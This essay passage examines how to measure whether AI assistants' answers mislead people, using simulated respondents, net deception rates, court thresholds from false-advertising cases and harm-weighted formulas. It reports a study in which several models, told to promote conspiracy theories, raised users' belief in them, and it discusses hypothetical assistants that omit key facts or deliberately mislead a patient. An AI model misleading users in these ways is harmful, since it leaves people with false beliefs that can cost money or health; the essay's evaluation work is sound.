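Greater capability could make one problem worse, because a more capable model has more knowledge to ignore when it stands in for a user. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 popular myths were true, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Llama 4 each endorsed 8% of them, Llama 3.3 endorsed 22% and GPT-4o 24%. The corresponding figures for psychology students in an earlier study were 51% and 63%.

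The researchers asked the models for the truth, not for what a typical person would say, so the gap shows what a model would have to suppress to simulate a listener, but not whether it can suppress it. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* gives a hint about whether it can. When playing a participant, reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, most often chose "strongly disagree", and on average they agreed with the statements less than people did. Some of the statements were false, so the models may have been judging them on their merits instead of staying in character.

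*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes the difficulty as getting a model to "unknow" things. Models trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, do reproduce many typical human mistakes, though usually less often than people make them. The paper proposes adding a supervisor model that estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and lets the simulated person use the fact with that probability. The idea is sensible, but it moves the problem to the supervisor, which would need an accurate estimate of how many users have thought about placebos.

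The supplement answer deceives people because they lack knowledge about clinical trials that a language model has. If the model still uses that knowledge when it simulates a reader, it will detect that the assistant never mentioned a comparison group. The false-belief rates for simulated readers might then be 12% after the misleading answer and 8% after the full one, instead of the 46% and 18% in the invented experiment. The net rate would be 4 points instead of 28, and the developer would conclude that the omission hardly matters.

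A model can also miss the implied claim because it reads too literally. *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a user experience study, found that simulated participants picked up the intent behind a question inconsistently at best. When asked at the end whether they had anything else to share, many human participants gave feedback on the test, while GPT answered only "yes" or "no". A reader who took the supplement answer that literally would learn that certain people slept 20 minutes longer, but infer nothing about why.

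Prompting can push the error in the other direction. When Koopman and Zuccon also gave the models a short passage arguing for each myth, endorsement rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, but was only 4% for Llama 4. An evaluator could probably find a prompt that makes some model as gullible as the public on average, but that wouldn't make it gullible about the same things.

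### Where simulations have done well

The best case for simulated respondents comes from market research. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had said how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. When GPT-4o had to pick a number from 1 to 5, it nearly always chose 3, while people mostly chose 4 or 5. The researchers then let it answer in its own words and used a program to compare each reply with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. This produced a much more realistic spread of ratings.

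To judge whether the model ranked products as people did, they calculated:

Correlation attainment = correlation between simulated and human averages / correlation between two halves of the human sample

The denominator is roughly the best anyone could expect, since even two groups of people don't agree perfectly. GPT-4o reached 90%, while a conventional statistical model trained on half of the surveys reached only 65% on the other half. Several of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive or for the consultancy that developed the method, but the result is still impressive and suggests that simulations could help assess materiality by showing which claims are likely to attract buyers.

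Simulations of particular people have also had some success. Toubia (2025) describes a project that built "digital twins" of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins matched people's answers to new questions 72% of the time, which was 88% as often as people matched their own earlier answers.

None of this shows that a simulation can measure belief change. In one of Maier and colleagues' experiments, Gemini received no demographic details about the person it was playing. Its spread of ratings closely matched people's (a similarity of 0.91 out of 1), but its correlation attainment fell from 92% to 50%. People liked almost all the products about equally, so a simulation could match the spread of their ratings even if its own ratings depended little on what it was shown.

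A net rate depends entirely on how people react to what they are shown. If simulated readers gave the false answer 33% of the time after the misleading supplement answer and 31% after the full one, their overall rate would be 32%, the same as the human readers' rate, but their net rate would be 2 points instead of 28. If the simulation gave 60% and 32%, it would match the human net rate of 28 points, but its overall rate would be 46%.

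Language models have trouble reproducing even average opinions on questions that have rarely been asked before. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that a simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They wrote the report for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people. The Pew Research Center has less at stake, and its report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) also found that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Questions about what one chatbot's answer implied are very different from familiar poll questions, so simulations may do poorly on them too.

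### Synthetic surveys in court

Lawyers call surveys of simulated respondents "synthetic surveys", and consultants have begun to recommend them for planning surveys of real people. Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026), in *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, describe them as a way to explore ideas "rather than serving as evidence". All three work for the Brattle Group, which supplies expert witnesses. They suggest that lawyers could use them to decide whether a human survey is worth commissioning, to check draft questions for leading wording, and to see how sensitive the results might be to the survey's design. In some cases, this could partly replace a pilot study.

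Weemaes and two colleagues also warn that models may inherit the faults of the surveys they learn from. For example, people overstate traits that others admire, and it is unclear whether a simulation preserves, distorts or amplifies that tendency. The researchers are running a study to find out.

No American court appears to have ruled on whether a synthetic survey is admissible. The closest guidance concerns experts who use AI for other purposes. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to come from reliable principles and methods. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025), an article by the law firm Willkie, warns that judges may exclude opinions based on an AI tool that the expert cannot explain. A federal court in New York admitted an expert who had asked ChatGPT how to attach the head of a tool to its handle, according to Winston & Strawn's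 *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*, but he had already finished his report and used the reply only to confirm his view.

A synthetic survey offered as proof of deception would be in a much weaker position, because the simulation would be the basis of the opinion. It would also have difficulty meeting the standard in the Maalox case, which concerns how consumers actually react. One advantage is that the other side could rerun it with different wording if the same model was still available, which nobody can do with the original participants in a human survey.

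### Checking a simulated audience against people

An evaluator who wants to rely on a simulated audience should first show that it predicts human results. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Fix the simulation in advance.** Choose the model, prompts, questions and scoring before seeing any human data, along with the largest acceptable error. Otherwise it is easy to keep adjusting the prompt until the numbers match.
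2. **Test people on many messages.** These should include false claims, misleading omissions and accurate answers, each with a control version. They should be new, so that the model cannot have seen people's reactions in training. Twenty pairs with 150 people for each version would take 6,000 participants, and each net rate would have a margin of error of roughly 10 points.
3. **Run the simulation on the same messages** and calculate the same net rates.
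4. **Compare the net rates, not the overall levels.** Correlation attainment shows whether the simulation ranks messages correctly, but the sizes have to match as well. If the human net rates are 10, 20 and 30 points and the simulated ones are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect and every figure is five times too small.
5. **Compare it with something simpler**, such as predicting the average human net rate for every message. Most of the models that predicted belief shifts in the study of everyday advice failed a similar test.
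6. **Look at topics and groups separately**, since errors can cancel out in the total.

If the simulated figures are consistently too small, the evaluator can estimate a correction from half of the messages and test it on the other half. Getting the same answer from repeated simulations does not replace any of these checks. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with both simulated and human respondents. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises their findings, reporting that the simulated samples became consistent with each other but did not come to match the human responses equally well.

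Passing the test shows only that a simulation is accurate for messages like those tested. If a developer then trains an assistant to leave simulated listeners with accurate beliefs, the assistant may learn to write answers that do this for the simulated listeners but not for people. The developer would therefore need to repeat at least part of the test with people, using the newly trained assistant's answers.

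A simulation that tracks people only roughly can still make a human study go further. Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 of an assistant's answers and can afford to test a random 50 on people:

Estimated net rate = simulated average for all answers + average of (human − simulated) for the answers tested on people

Suppose the simulated average is 6 points for all 2,000 answers. If the 50 answers also tested with people average 15 points in the human results and 7 in the simulation, the estimate is 6 + (15 − 7) = 14 points. Choosing the 50 at random keeps the estimate unbiased even if the simulation is consistently wrong. But if the simulated figures are unrelated to the human ones, adding them only makes the estimate noisier, and the evaluator should use the human results alone.

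A simulated audience that fails the test still has some uses. Researchers can try out a questionnaire on it before paying participants, which may reveal a confusing question or a missing option. It can also suggest ways people might misread an answer, which researchers can then turn into closed questions. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that Prolific's researchers, who compared simulations with 996 Americans, also recommend simulations for exploratory work but not for measurement, though Prolific has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

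Simulated listeners can also help when misleading real people would be too dangerous, as in testing an assistant that might talk patients out of taking their medicine. If a simulated patient ends up believing the medicine is unnecessary, the developer has good reason to examine the conversation and fix the assistant. The developer learns little if the simulated patient isn't persuaded, because the model playing the patient probably already knew what the medicine was for.

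## How many misled people are enough

A good experiment can show that leaving out the placebo result misled a net 28% of readers, but it can't show whether 28% is too many. American judges have to decide how many is too many whenever a company brings a sound survey to court, and they have no agreed number. Some judges refuse to consider the survey because they find that the advertisement is clear and no reasonable person would misread it.

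### The rough 20% rule

Under the Lanham Act, a misleading message has to deceive, or tend to deceive, a substantial portion of its intended audience. The statute gives no percentage. *Deceit and Denial* (Horvath, Steckel and Shampanier, 2016), a set of slides for an American Bar Association webinar, puts the working figure at a net rate of about 20% ("net of noise").

The figure is lower in trademark cases, where courts decide whether people confuse two brands. Written Description (2019), a law blog, reports that Bernstein, a speaker on a panel, said the unofficial "magic number" is around 15%. In a 1976 case, the owner of Beefeater gin sued a restaurant called Sign of the Beefeater, and 15% of survey respondents thought the gin's distiller sponsored the restaurant. The trial court considered this percentage small. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed because the case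 involved "the entire restaurant-going community", but it added that the required percentage may vary from case to case.

Bernstein pointed out that many of these precedents date from before researchers regularly used control groups, so the 15% was a gross figure. In a later dispute over "South Beach" food bars, researchers used a control version named "Solutions". Written Description asks whether a net 7% in a modern survey should count for as much as the old 15%, and doesn't find a clear answer. The two results are equivalent if 8% of people in 1976 would have connected any restaurant with a gin company.

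Statistics can show whether a net rate is distinguishable from zero, but not how much deception a court should tolerate. No statistical calculation therefore produces 15% or 20%. The difference needed to distinguish a net rate from zero depends on the number of participants. With 300 people in each group, as in the supplement experiment, about 7 points is usually enough, while with 30,000 in each group, less than 1 point is enough.

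Whether the supplement answer passes a 20% bar depends on the control. It passes when compared with the full answer, with a net rate of 28 points, but fails when compared with no answer, with a net rate of 16 points. The second result is less certain because its margin of error extends above 20%. Both figures would pass a 15% bar.

Comparing against people who saw no message also limits how high the net rate can go. In the magazine study by Russo and colleagues, 94% of people who hadn't seen the Carlton advertisement already held the false belief. The advertisement could have added at most 6 points, so its net rate could not have reached 20%, however misleading it was.

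### Whether a survey can settle what words mean

A court applies these percentages only if it is willing to look at the survey. In the infant formula case, the trial judge relied on a survey of mothers to stop Abbott from using the slogan "1st Choice of Doctors". Easterbrook (2000), in *Mead Johnson & Company v. Abbott Laboratories*, wrote the Seventh Circuit's opinion reversing that decision. The argument has three steps:

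1. The slogan means that more doctors prefer Similac than any rival product.
2. This is true, as the survey of physicians showed.
3. A survey can't make the slogan false by showing that people give it another meaning.

The third step is the controversial one. Most of the mothers surveyed thought the slogan required a majority of doctors. If the law adopted that standard, Abbott would lose even though its product came first, because it came first without a majority. A company could check its claim against a dictionary and good data and still not know what standard would emerge from a later survey. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2012) explains that Easterbrook based the ruling on the First Amendment, out of concern that the opposite result would discourage companies from making truthful claims.

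The first step is also open to question. The trial judge in the Southern District of Indiana had called the same slogan "deeply and almost ingeniously ambiguous". When experienced judges disagree about whether a phrase is clear, evidence of how ordinary readers understood it seems worth having. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor who blogs about false advertising, calls the rationale "pernicious" in *sweetness and power* (2007), although she notes that the Seventh Circuit backtracked from part of it in an amended opinion. According to a later court's quotation on the legal database vLex, the amended opinion describes whether a claim is false or misleading as "an issue of fact rather than law".

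The two companies took the argument to the Supreme Court. According to *Similac claim*, in the trade newsletter The Tan Sheet, Mead Johnson complained that the ruling made evidence of consumer perception "legally irrelevant", and Abbott replied that consumer research can't determine how much support an advertiser needs for a claim. Abbott's objection is a good one against asking mothers what share of doctors would make the slogan true, because they would then be setting the standard, but it is much weaker against asking what the label led them to believe about doctors.

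### The rum that 18% thought was Cuban

The Third Circuit took a similar approach in 2011. Bacardi sold a rum called Havana Club. The label showed the name in large letters and "Puerto Rican Rum" in smaller but still prominent ones, and the back said the rum came from Puerto Rico. A competitor, Pernod Ricard, presented a survey in which about 18% of people who looked at the bottle thought the rum was made in Cuba or from Cuban ingredients.

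Jordan (2011), in *Pernod Ricard USA, LLC v. Bacardi U.S.A., Inc*, concluded that no reasonable interpretation of the whole label could make it false or misleading. Jordan reasoned that the label plainly stated where the rum came from, that a reasonable person who read this could not still believe the rum was Cuban, and that the survey therefore had "no helpful part to play". *The Truth Hurts* (2011), by Patterson Belknap, the law firm that won the infant formula appeal, welcomes the decision as protection for accurate and unambiguous claims. *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment With Consumer Survey Evidence* (2011), by Bacardi's lawyers at Kelley Drye, notes that Jordan did not rule out that an accurate, unambiguous statement could mislead.

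The rule protects companies from having to change a label just because some people don't read it, and it may also protect the other 82%. At the trademark panel, Barton Beebe argued that courts should consider the people who aren't confused, since they may benefit from a name or message that misleads a minority.

The argument is weakest where it claims that the label must have corrected any false impression. That claim is a prediction about readers, and it apparently failed for 18% of them. The survey may have been flawed, and a control label with a different name would have shown how many people guess "Cuba" for any rum. But a possible flaw is a reason to examine the survey rather than ignore it. In the Maalox case, the same court had required evidence of how consumers actually react. Together, the two decisions require a company to produce such evidence but let a judge set it aside if it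 conflicts with the judge's own reading.

Judges who don't use surveys still have to estimate what the public thinks. Beebe told the panel about a case over girdles sold as "Miss Seventeen", in which the judge apparently walked around the courthouse asking teenage girls whether they connected the girdles with *Seventeen* magazine. This was also a survey, but its sampling frame was very poor.

Clear and truthful words can also mislead. Tushnet (2019), in *major beer battle turns on mead johnson*, retells an apocryphal story about a cannery that was stuck with pale salmon and labelled it "Guaranteed not to turn pink in the can!" Shoppers would infer that pink salmon had something wrong with it, although this wasn't written on the label and none of the label's words were ambiguous. The supplement answer is similar, because "people slept 20 minutes longer" is clear. The reasoning in the rum case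 would not excuse that answer, because Bacardi's label included the fact that corrected the false impression, whereas the assistant left out the fact that would have corrected its own.

### The pasta slogan that 57% misread

Consumers can't sue under the Lanham Act, so they rely on state laws, which generally require that a message be likely to deceive a reasonable consumer. In *Jessani v. Monini North America*, an appeals court repeated that it isn't enough if a label "might conceivably be misunderstood by some few consumers". Courts sometimes rule against plaintiffs under this standard even when they claim that many more people were misled. *Survey evidence disregarded in another vanilla case* (Tushnet, 2021) describes a court that disregarded a survey in which, according to the plaintiffs, over 43% of people were wrong about where a product's vanilla taste came from. The court reasoned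 that a survey couldn't change what reasonable consumers would understand.

The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, added a rule about packaging in *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), a case about hair products labelled "Nature Fusion". A court can use the back label to resolve an ambiguity on the front, but an unambiguously deceptive front label still counts as deceptive even if the package corrects it elsewhere.

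The court decided *Sinatro v. Barilla*, a class action over pasta boxes labeled "Italy's #1 Brand of Pasta", under this rule. Barilla made the pasta in Iowa and New York, and the side of the box said "Made in the U.S.A. with U.S.A. and imported ingredients". In the plaintiffs' survey, 57% of people said the slogan communicated that the ingredients came from Italy, 32.3% said it did not, and 10.7% were unsure.

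At a hearing about the slogan "Italy's #1 brand of pasta", Judge Krishnan treated a split in how people interpreted it as a sign that it was ambiguous. Courthouse News' *Fight over ‘Italy’s #1 brand of pasta’ in hot water* (2025) quotes the judge as reasoning that if 57% interpreted it one way, "a wide group of people interprets it another way". On this view, a survey would help the plaintiffs only if it showed that almost everyone was misled.

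Krishnan ruled for Barilla on September 30, 2026. As Tushnet (2026), in *consumer false advertising plaintiffs can’t use surveys the way competitors can*, explains, the decision rests on two main points:

- The survey asked about only one meaning and so steered people towards it. Krishnan excluded it, and found that the remaining evidence couldn't support a verdict that the public was likely to be deceived.
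- Reasonable consumers would need more information before concluding that the slogan was about ingredients. This made it ambiguous, so the side of the box counted, and it stated where Barilla made the pasta.

Krishnan also wanted a rule that courts could apply easily and that gave sellers clear guidance. According to the ruling, the plaintiffs' narrower definition of ambiguity would make a company liable for any label that could have "at least one concrete false meaning".

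Tushnet replies that when competitors sue, a label already counts as deceptive if a substantial number of reasonable consumers take the false meaning from it. Competitors can add up the effect on a varied audience. Courts set a higher standard for consumers in a class action because they have to rely on a presumption that everyone is likely to be deceived. Tushnet says this higher standard isn't logically necessary. It means that a rival pasta company could win a suit over the same slogan that customers had sued over and lost.

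The judge's criticism of the survey has some merit. When Barilla's expert repeated it with five possible meanings instead of one, the share of respondents who thought the ingredients came from Italy fell to 42.3%. But the judge also reasoned that mentioning Italian ingredients could itself suggest the idea to respondents, and Tushnet asks whether any closed question would be acceptable on that basis. A control group would have addressed this problem better than excluding the survey.

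Barilla's expert then removed people considered inattentive or confused. Excluding those who thought a "non-GMO" label means gluten-free reduced the 42.3% to 34.2%. Also excluding those who thought the slogan meant Barilla was Italy's oldest pasta producer reduced it to 27.5%. Tushnet objects that this treats real consumers as unreasonable, and says even 27.5% would be more than enough under the Lanham Act. That may be too confident, because these are gross figures. If 10% of people would have given the same answer about a box without the slogan, the net rate would be only 17.5 points.

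Barilla's own survey also suggests that people didn't split into two camps. In it, 84.0% said the slogan communicated that Barilla was Italy's most popular brand. Since 84.0% and 42.3% add up to 126.3%, at least 26.3% of people must have taken both messages from the box. Someone can correctly understand that Barilla is popular in Italy and still believe that the wheat is Italian. The side of the box didn't clear things up for everyone either, since the plaintiffs' lawyer said that people in the plaintiffs' survey could inspect the whole box.

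Other judges have been more open to such claims. Donna Ryu, an earlier judge in the Barilla case, let the suit go ahead, according to Good Morning America's *Lawsuit against Barilla over slogan 'Italy's No.1 brand of pasta' may proceed*. In June 2026, another court refused to dismiss a suit over Walgreens plastic cutlery that was labelled "dishwasher safe" but was safe only on the top rack. Tushnet (2026), in *“dishwasher safe” wasn’t too ambiguous to deceive where cutlery was top-rack only*, reports that Walgreens had relied on the *McGinity* rule.

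### Whether careless readers should count

A developer could similarly defend an AI system by saying that anyone who reads its answers properly will understand them. Courts haven't always accepted this defence. An older New York standard protected "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous", who buy on general impressions without stopping to analyse them.

In an experiment, the control group solves much of the problem, because the net rate excludes people who would have misunderstood even the full supplement answer. The 28 points represent errors that one extra sentence would have prevented. Some of the readers who made them may also have been careless, but they should still count because the assistant could have prevented their mistakes.

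The important question is then how hard the error would be to prevent. Tushnet (2017), in *In re: 100% Grated Parmesan Cheese Marketing & Sales*, makes this argument about cheese that contained other ingredients. If some consumers are deceived, she argues, it shouldn't matter that others aren't, unless a cost-benefit analysis shows otherwise, and a seller with a good way of telling the truth without deceiving anyone should use it. An AI assistant usually has one, because adding a sentence takes almost no effort. Earlier messages may also show that a user has misunderstood something, which is information a food company doesn't have when it prints a label.

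An assistant that warned against every possible misreading would give answers too long for anyone to finish, so researchers should test whether a longer answer improves readers' beliefs overall. Easterbrook's concern about accurate words also applies here. Suppose an assistant correctly calls a result "statistically significant", and a third of users think this means the effect was large. It would be harsh for a regulator to fine the developer for using the term correctly. But if the developer finds the misunderstanding in its own tests, it can easily have the assistant explain the term without threatening anyone's freedom of speech.

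Evaluators should be wary of copying Barilla's exclusions. Dropping participants who misunderstood something else in the answer would make almost any assistant look better, even though those people use assistants too. If some exclusions are necessary, researchers should decide on them in advance and report the results with and without them.

### When a small share matters

A fixed 20% bar treats every false belief as equally serious. This is tolerable when the typical loss is the price of a box of pasta, but people also ask AI systems about medicines and debts. A simple way to take the stakes into account is:

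Expected loss = number of readers × net rate × share of misled people who act on the belief × average loss to each of them

The share who act comes from a measure of materiality, such as offering participants the chance to buy the product. The table applies the formula to three invented examples, each with 100,000 readers.

| False belief | Net rate | Share who act | Loss to each | Expected loss |
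|---|---|---|---|---|
| This pasta is made with Italian wheat | 40% | 10% | $1 | $4,000 |
| This supplement works better than a placebo | 28% | 25% | $20 | $140,000 |
| It is safe to double the dose of this blood pressure drug | 1% | 50% | $10,000 | $5,000,000 |

A 20% threshold would flag the pasta and the supplement but miss the drug, which does by far the most damage. The dollar figures are crude, and pricing an injury is contentious. But the estimate for the drug would have to be about 36 times too high for the supplement to be the more urgent problem.

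The same formula can set a different bar for each belief. An answer is worth fixing if the expected loss exceeds the cost of fixing it:

Lowest net rate worth fixing = cost of fixing / (number of readers × share who act × loss to each)

Suppose that fixing and retesting an answer costs $50,000, and that the new version would remove the whole loss. The bar is then 10% for the supplement, so both the 16-point and the 28-point net rates would justify a rewrite. The bar is 0.01% for the drug and 500% for the pasta, so fixing the pasta answer would never be worthwhile with only 100,000 readers. With 10 million readers, each bar would be a hundred times lower, and a net rate above 5% would justify fixing the pasta answer. A small share of an audience of hundreds of millions can therefore matter even if each person loses little. The Seventh Circuit's remark about the whole restaurant-going community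 suggests a similar concern with absolute numbers.

For the most dangerous beliefs, the threshold can be too low to test on people. Detecting a net rate of 1% would take about 2,300 people in each group if 1% of the control group held the false belief, and about 24,000 if 18% did. Detecting a net rate of 0.01% would take far too many people to be practical. For these beliefs, evaluators would do better to borrow the rule courts use for literally false claims, which doesn't depend on how many people believed them. If an assistant wrongly tells people that doubling the dose is safe, the developer should fix it without waiting for a survey.

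Weighting by harm also makes it easier for whoever does the weighting to reach a convenient result. A developer that wanted to keep its answer about the supplement unchanged could assume that only 5% of misled people buy the supplement, which would raise the bar to 50%. A fixed bar is cruder but harder to manipulate. Tushnet made a related point in a 2026 brief about trademark law, arguing that what counts as "substantial" and who counts as "reasonable" are normative judgments even though the legal test sounds factual.

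### Averages that hide badly misled users

Many AI experiments report the average change in belief instead of the share of people misled, which can hide serious failures. Suppose 1,000 people rate a claim from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an assistant. If 950 move 2 points towards the truth and 50 move 30 points away from it, the average rating moves 0.4 points towards the truth, even though 5% of people were badly misled.

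Researchers should also report what share of each group moved far away from the truth. They need a control group to account for random changes between the two ratings. If 5% of the test group and 3% of the control group moved at least 25 points away from the truth, the net rate of large shifts would be 2%. Researchers should choose the cut-off before they see the data, so they can't pick one that makes the assistant look good or bad.

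An average can also hide who was misled. In the earlier example, the supplement answer misled a net 28% of all readers, but a net 40% of those who slept badly, the group most likely to spend money on the supplement. A developer that applied a threshold only to the overall result could pass a system that regularly misleads the people who most need accurate advice.

### Comparing models instead of setting a bar

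Evaluators can avoid choosing a threshold by comparing how often two models mislead people. If they randomly assign users to one of two assistants, and 31% of the first group and 24% of the second end up with the false belief, the second assistant did better by 7 percentage points. This comparison doesn't need an untreated group. It works particularly well for updates, because a developer can require that a new version mislead no more people than the old one.

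A model that does better than its competitors may still be bad. When Costello and colleagues told four models to promote conspiracy theories, Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by about 16 points, less than Grok 4 or Claude Opus 4.6 did. Someone comparing only those three would have chosen Gemini. But the fourth model, GPT-5.2, lowered belief, so a much better result was possible. If every company measures itself against its competitors, they can all pass without improving.

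A law can't easily rely on such comparisons, because it has to tell each company what is forbidden. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses harm as its threshold instead of a percentage. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

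The ban can apply even if only one person is affected, and the Act's preamble says that harm may accumulate over time. The ban would probably not cover the supplement answer, since wasting $20 is hardly significant harm and the assistant may have left out the placebo result through carelessness. An assistant that deliberately misled a single patient into stopping a necessary medicine would be a much stronger case, even though its net rate across all users would be almost zero.

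## Trusting a measurement made by an interested party

The figure that a court or an evaluator compares with its threshold often comes from someone with a stake in the result. In an advertising case, one side hires the survey expert, and AI developers often test their own models. Either can get a convenient figure without inventing data, because a survey involves many defensible choices and each can change the result.

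Kraft, which sells Cracker Barrel cheese, sued to stop a restaurant chain with a similar name from selling ham in grocery stores. Writing for the Seventh Circuit in *Kraft Foods Group Brands LLC v. Cracker Barrel Old Country Store, Inc.*, Posner (2013) ruled for Kraft but warned that surveys by experts hired for a lawsuit are "prone to bias". The experts have many designs to choose from, the party paying them can suppress an unfavorable survey, and the pay is usually generous.

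Posner also doubted Kraft's own survey. About a quarter of the 300 people shown a photograph of the chain's ham said its maker also sold cheese, while none of the 100 people shown a Smithfield ham did. Posner called the relevance of this "obscure", because Kraft worried that people would blame it for bad ham. That seems too harsh, since someone who connects the ham with the cheese may well think the same company makes both.

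In *Posner likes trademarks, hates surveys*, Tushnet (2013) describes Posner's opinion as a mixture of scepticism and credulity. Posner asserted, without a survey, that generally only very cost-conscious shoppers read the labels on cheap groceries carefully, but he conceded that judges have biases and blind spots too.

### Pilots that nobody reports

A control that keeps part of the disputed message lowers the net rate, and a leading question can raise the share of people who seem misled. An opponent can usually see both in the questionnaire, but unreported pilot surveys are harder to detect.

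Suppose an expert working for the assistant's developer pilots four reasonable wordings of the question about the placebo. With enough participants, the wordings would give net rates of 18, 22, 26 and 30 points. The expert chooses the wording that gives 18 and runs the full survey honestly with new participants. The result will be about 18 points, and someone who reads only the final report can't tell that the other wordings gave higher rates. Using new participants removes the effect of luck in the pilot, but not the effect of choosing the wording.

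A company can also get a lower rate by chance if it repeats a survey and reports only the lowest result. If the true net rate is 28 points and the company runs the survey five times with 300 people in each group, the lowest result will average about 24 points.

Diamond and colleagues report that several courts have treated the absence of a survey as a sign that a proper one would not have supported the plaintiff. This only partly addresses withheld surveys, because a party can still withhold four surveys and present a fifth.

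### How 43% became less than 8%

People can disagree about how many people were misled even when they all have the same answers. In 1982, Coca-Cola, which makes Minute Maid orange juice, sued over a Tropicana commercial in which an athlete squeezed an orange and poured the juice into a Tropicana carton, while describing the product as "pure pasteurized juice as it comes from the orange". Coca-Cola argued that viewers would think the carton contained fresh, unprocessed juice.

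A research firm showed the commercial to 500 women in shopping malls. Interviewers asked what ideas it was trying to get across, what it showed, and, if a woman mentioned the squeezing, what that part suggested. Coca-Cola's expert, William Weilbacher, read the answers and concluded that 43% of the women thought the commercial portrayed the juice as fresh squeezed. The trial judge, Carter (1982), reached a much lower figure in the opinion, *Coca-Cola Co. v. Tropicana Products, Inc.*

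| Way of counting | Women counted | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Weilbacher's reading of all three answers | about 215 | 43% |
| The firm's "fresh/fresh squeezed" category, first question only | 156 | 31.2% |
| Only the phrases in that category that suggest fresh-squeezed juice | 74 | 14.8% |
| Carter's own reading of the answers | 75 | 15% |
| Carter's estimate after allowing for other meanings | at most half of the 75 | 7.5% or less |

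Carter rejected the later questions because they asked only about the pictures, which gave women no reason to mention the word "pasteurized". He also excluded vague answers such as "fresh", which Weilbacher agreed could mean "refreshing" or "100 percent pure". The first two steps are convincing, but the last, which halved the count again, is closer to a guess. Carter thought many women used "fresh squeezed" to mean that the juice wasn't made from concentrate, which it wasn't. The interviewers could have settled this by asking the women what they meant, but they asked only neutral follow-ups such as "anything else?"

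Weilbacher admitted that his coding was subjective, but believed that any other dispassionate expert would come within one or two percentage points of it. Researchers can test such a claim by having two people code the answers separately and calculating how far their agreement exceeds chance:

Agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The firm's count of 156 women can be compared with Carter's 75 because both use the first question. At best, all of Carter's 75 would be among the 156, and the two counts would agree on 419 of the 500 women, or 83.8%. Chance agreement is (0.312 × 0.15) + (0.688 × 0.85) = 0.632, so even in this best case, agreement beyond chance is only (0.838 − 0.632)/(1 − 0.632) = 0.56. The firm was sorting answers by topic while Carter was looking for a false belief, so the gap shows how much the count depends on the definition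 of the category, not that either was careless.

Carter had no second reader either, and had heard both sides' arguments before counting. Later that year, in *Coca-Cola Co. v. Tropicana Products, Inc.*, Cardamone (1982) reversed the decision for the Second Circuit, partly because Carter had wrongly found that the commercial was not false on its face. The count then no longer mattered, because a challenge to a literally false commercial doesn't require a survey.

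### Two supplement companies survey each other's advertising

In *In re Elysium Health-ChromaDex Litigation*, decided in 2022 and summarised by Tushnet, two supplement companies accused each other of false advertising. Each hired an expert to survey people about the other's claims.

| | Elysium's expert, Brian Sowers | ChromaDex's expert, Bruce Isaacson |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising tested | ChromaDex's homepage | Four sets of Elysium's advertising |
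| Main closed question | Does the page say anything about whether the FDA has reviewed the product for effectiveness? | Does the material communicate or imply this particular statement? |
| Example of a control | The same page, with a sentence saying the FDA had not done so | "25 years of research, conducted by us and others" instead of "25 years of research" |
| Net rates | 23.3% | 13%, 21.9%, 32.4% and 38.9% |

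The experts tested different advertisements, so their net rates don't show which expert was more biased. But their methods show how each side could benefit from a reasonable choice. Sowers's control page directly contradicted the false belief, which probably produced a higher net rate than removing the references to the FDA would have. Isaacson's question stated the disputed claim and asked whether the advertising implied it, which the court considered more leading than Sowers's question. ChromaDex nevertheless attacked Sowers's questions as leading.

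ChromaDex also pointed out that none of Sowers's participants had mentioned an FDA review of effectiveness in their answers to the open questions, which Sowers had not analysed. It could hardly have made this argument without the raw answers. The court allowed the closed questions because people may notice a message without thinking to mention it, but said that ChromaDex could question Sowers about the point.

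Isaacson concluded that a "substantial percentage" of people had taken certain messages from the advertising. When Elysium's lawyers asked which messages, he said he had an opinion only about the results as a whole. The court excluded that conclusion because each claim had to be misleading in its own right. Pooling the results would have hidden the weakest one. Only 102 to 110 people viewed each set of materials, so the margin of error on a net rate could reach 13 or 14 points, and the 13% net rate might have been due to chance.

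The Barilla case better shows how much the choice of expert can matter, because both sides tested the same slogan and their figures ranged from 27.5% to 57%.

### Surveys that hide doubt

A survey can also favour one side by not asking how sure people are. Beebe, Germano and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law* with three standard types of trademark survey. DuPont used one type to defend the Teflon name, and the other two measure confusion between brands.

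The experiments were based on recent lawsuits. Some participants chose from the usual answers, while others could also show how confident they were, for example on a seven-point scale. The second version revealed a great deal of uncertainty that the usual answers didn't capture. A "don't know" option doesn't solve this, because very few people choose it in trademark surveys. The first trademark surveys, about a century ago, measured how strongly people held their beliefs, but the practice was later abandoned.

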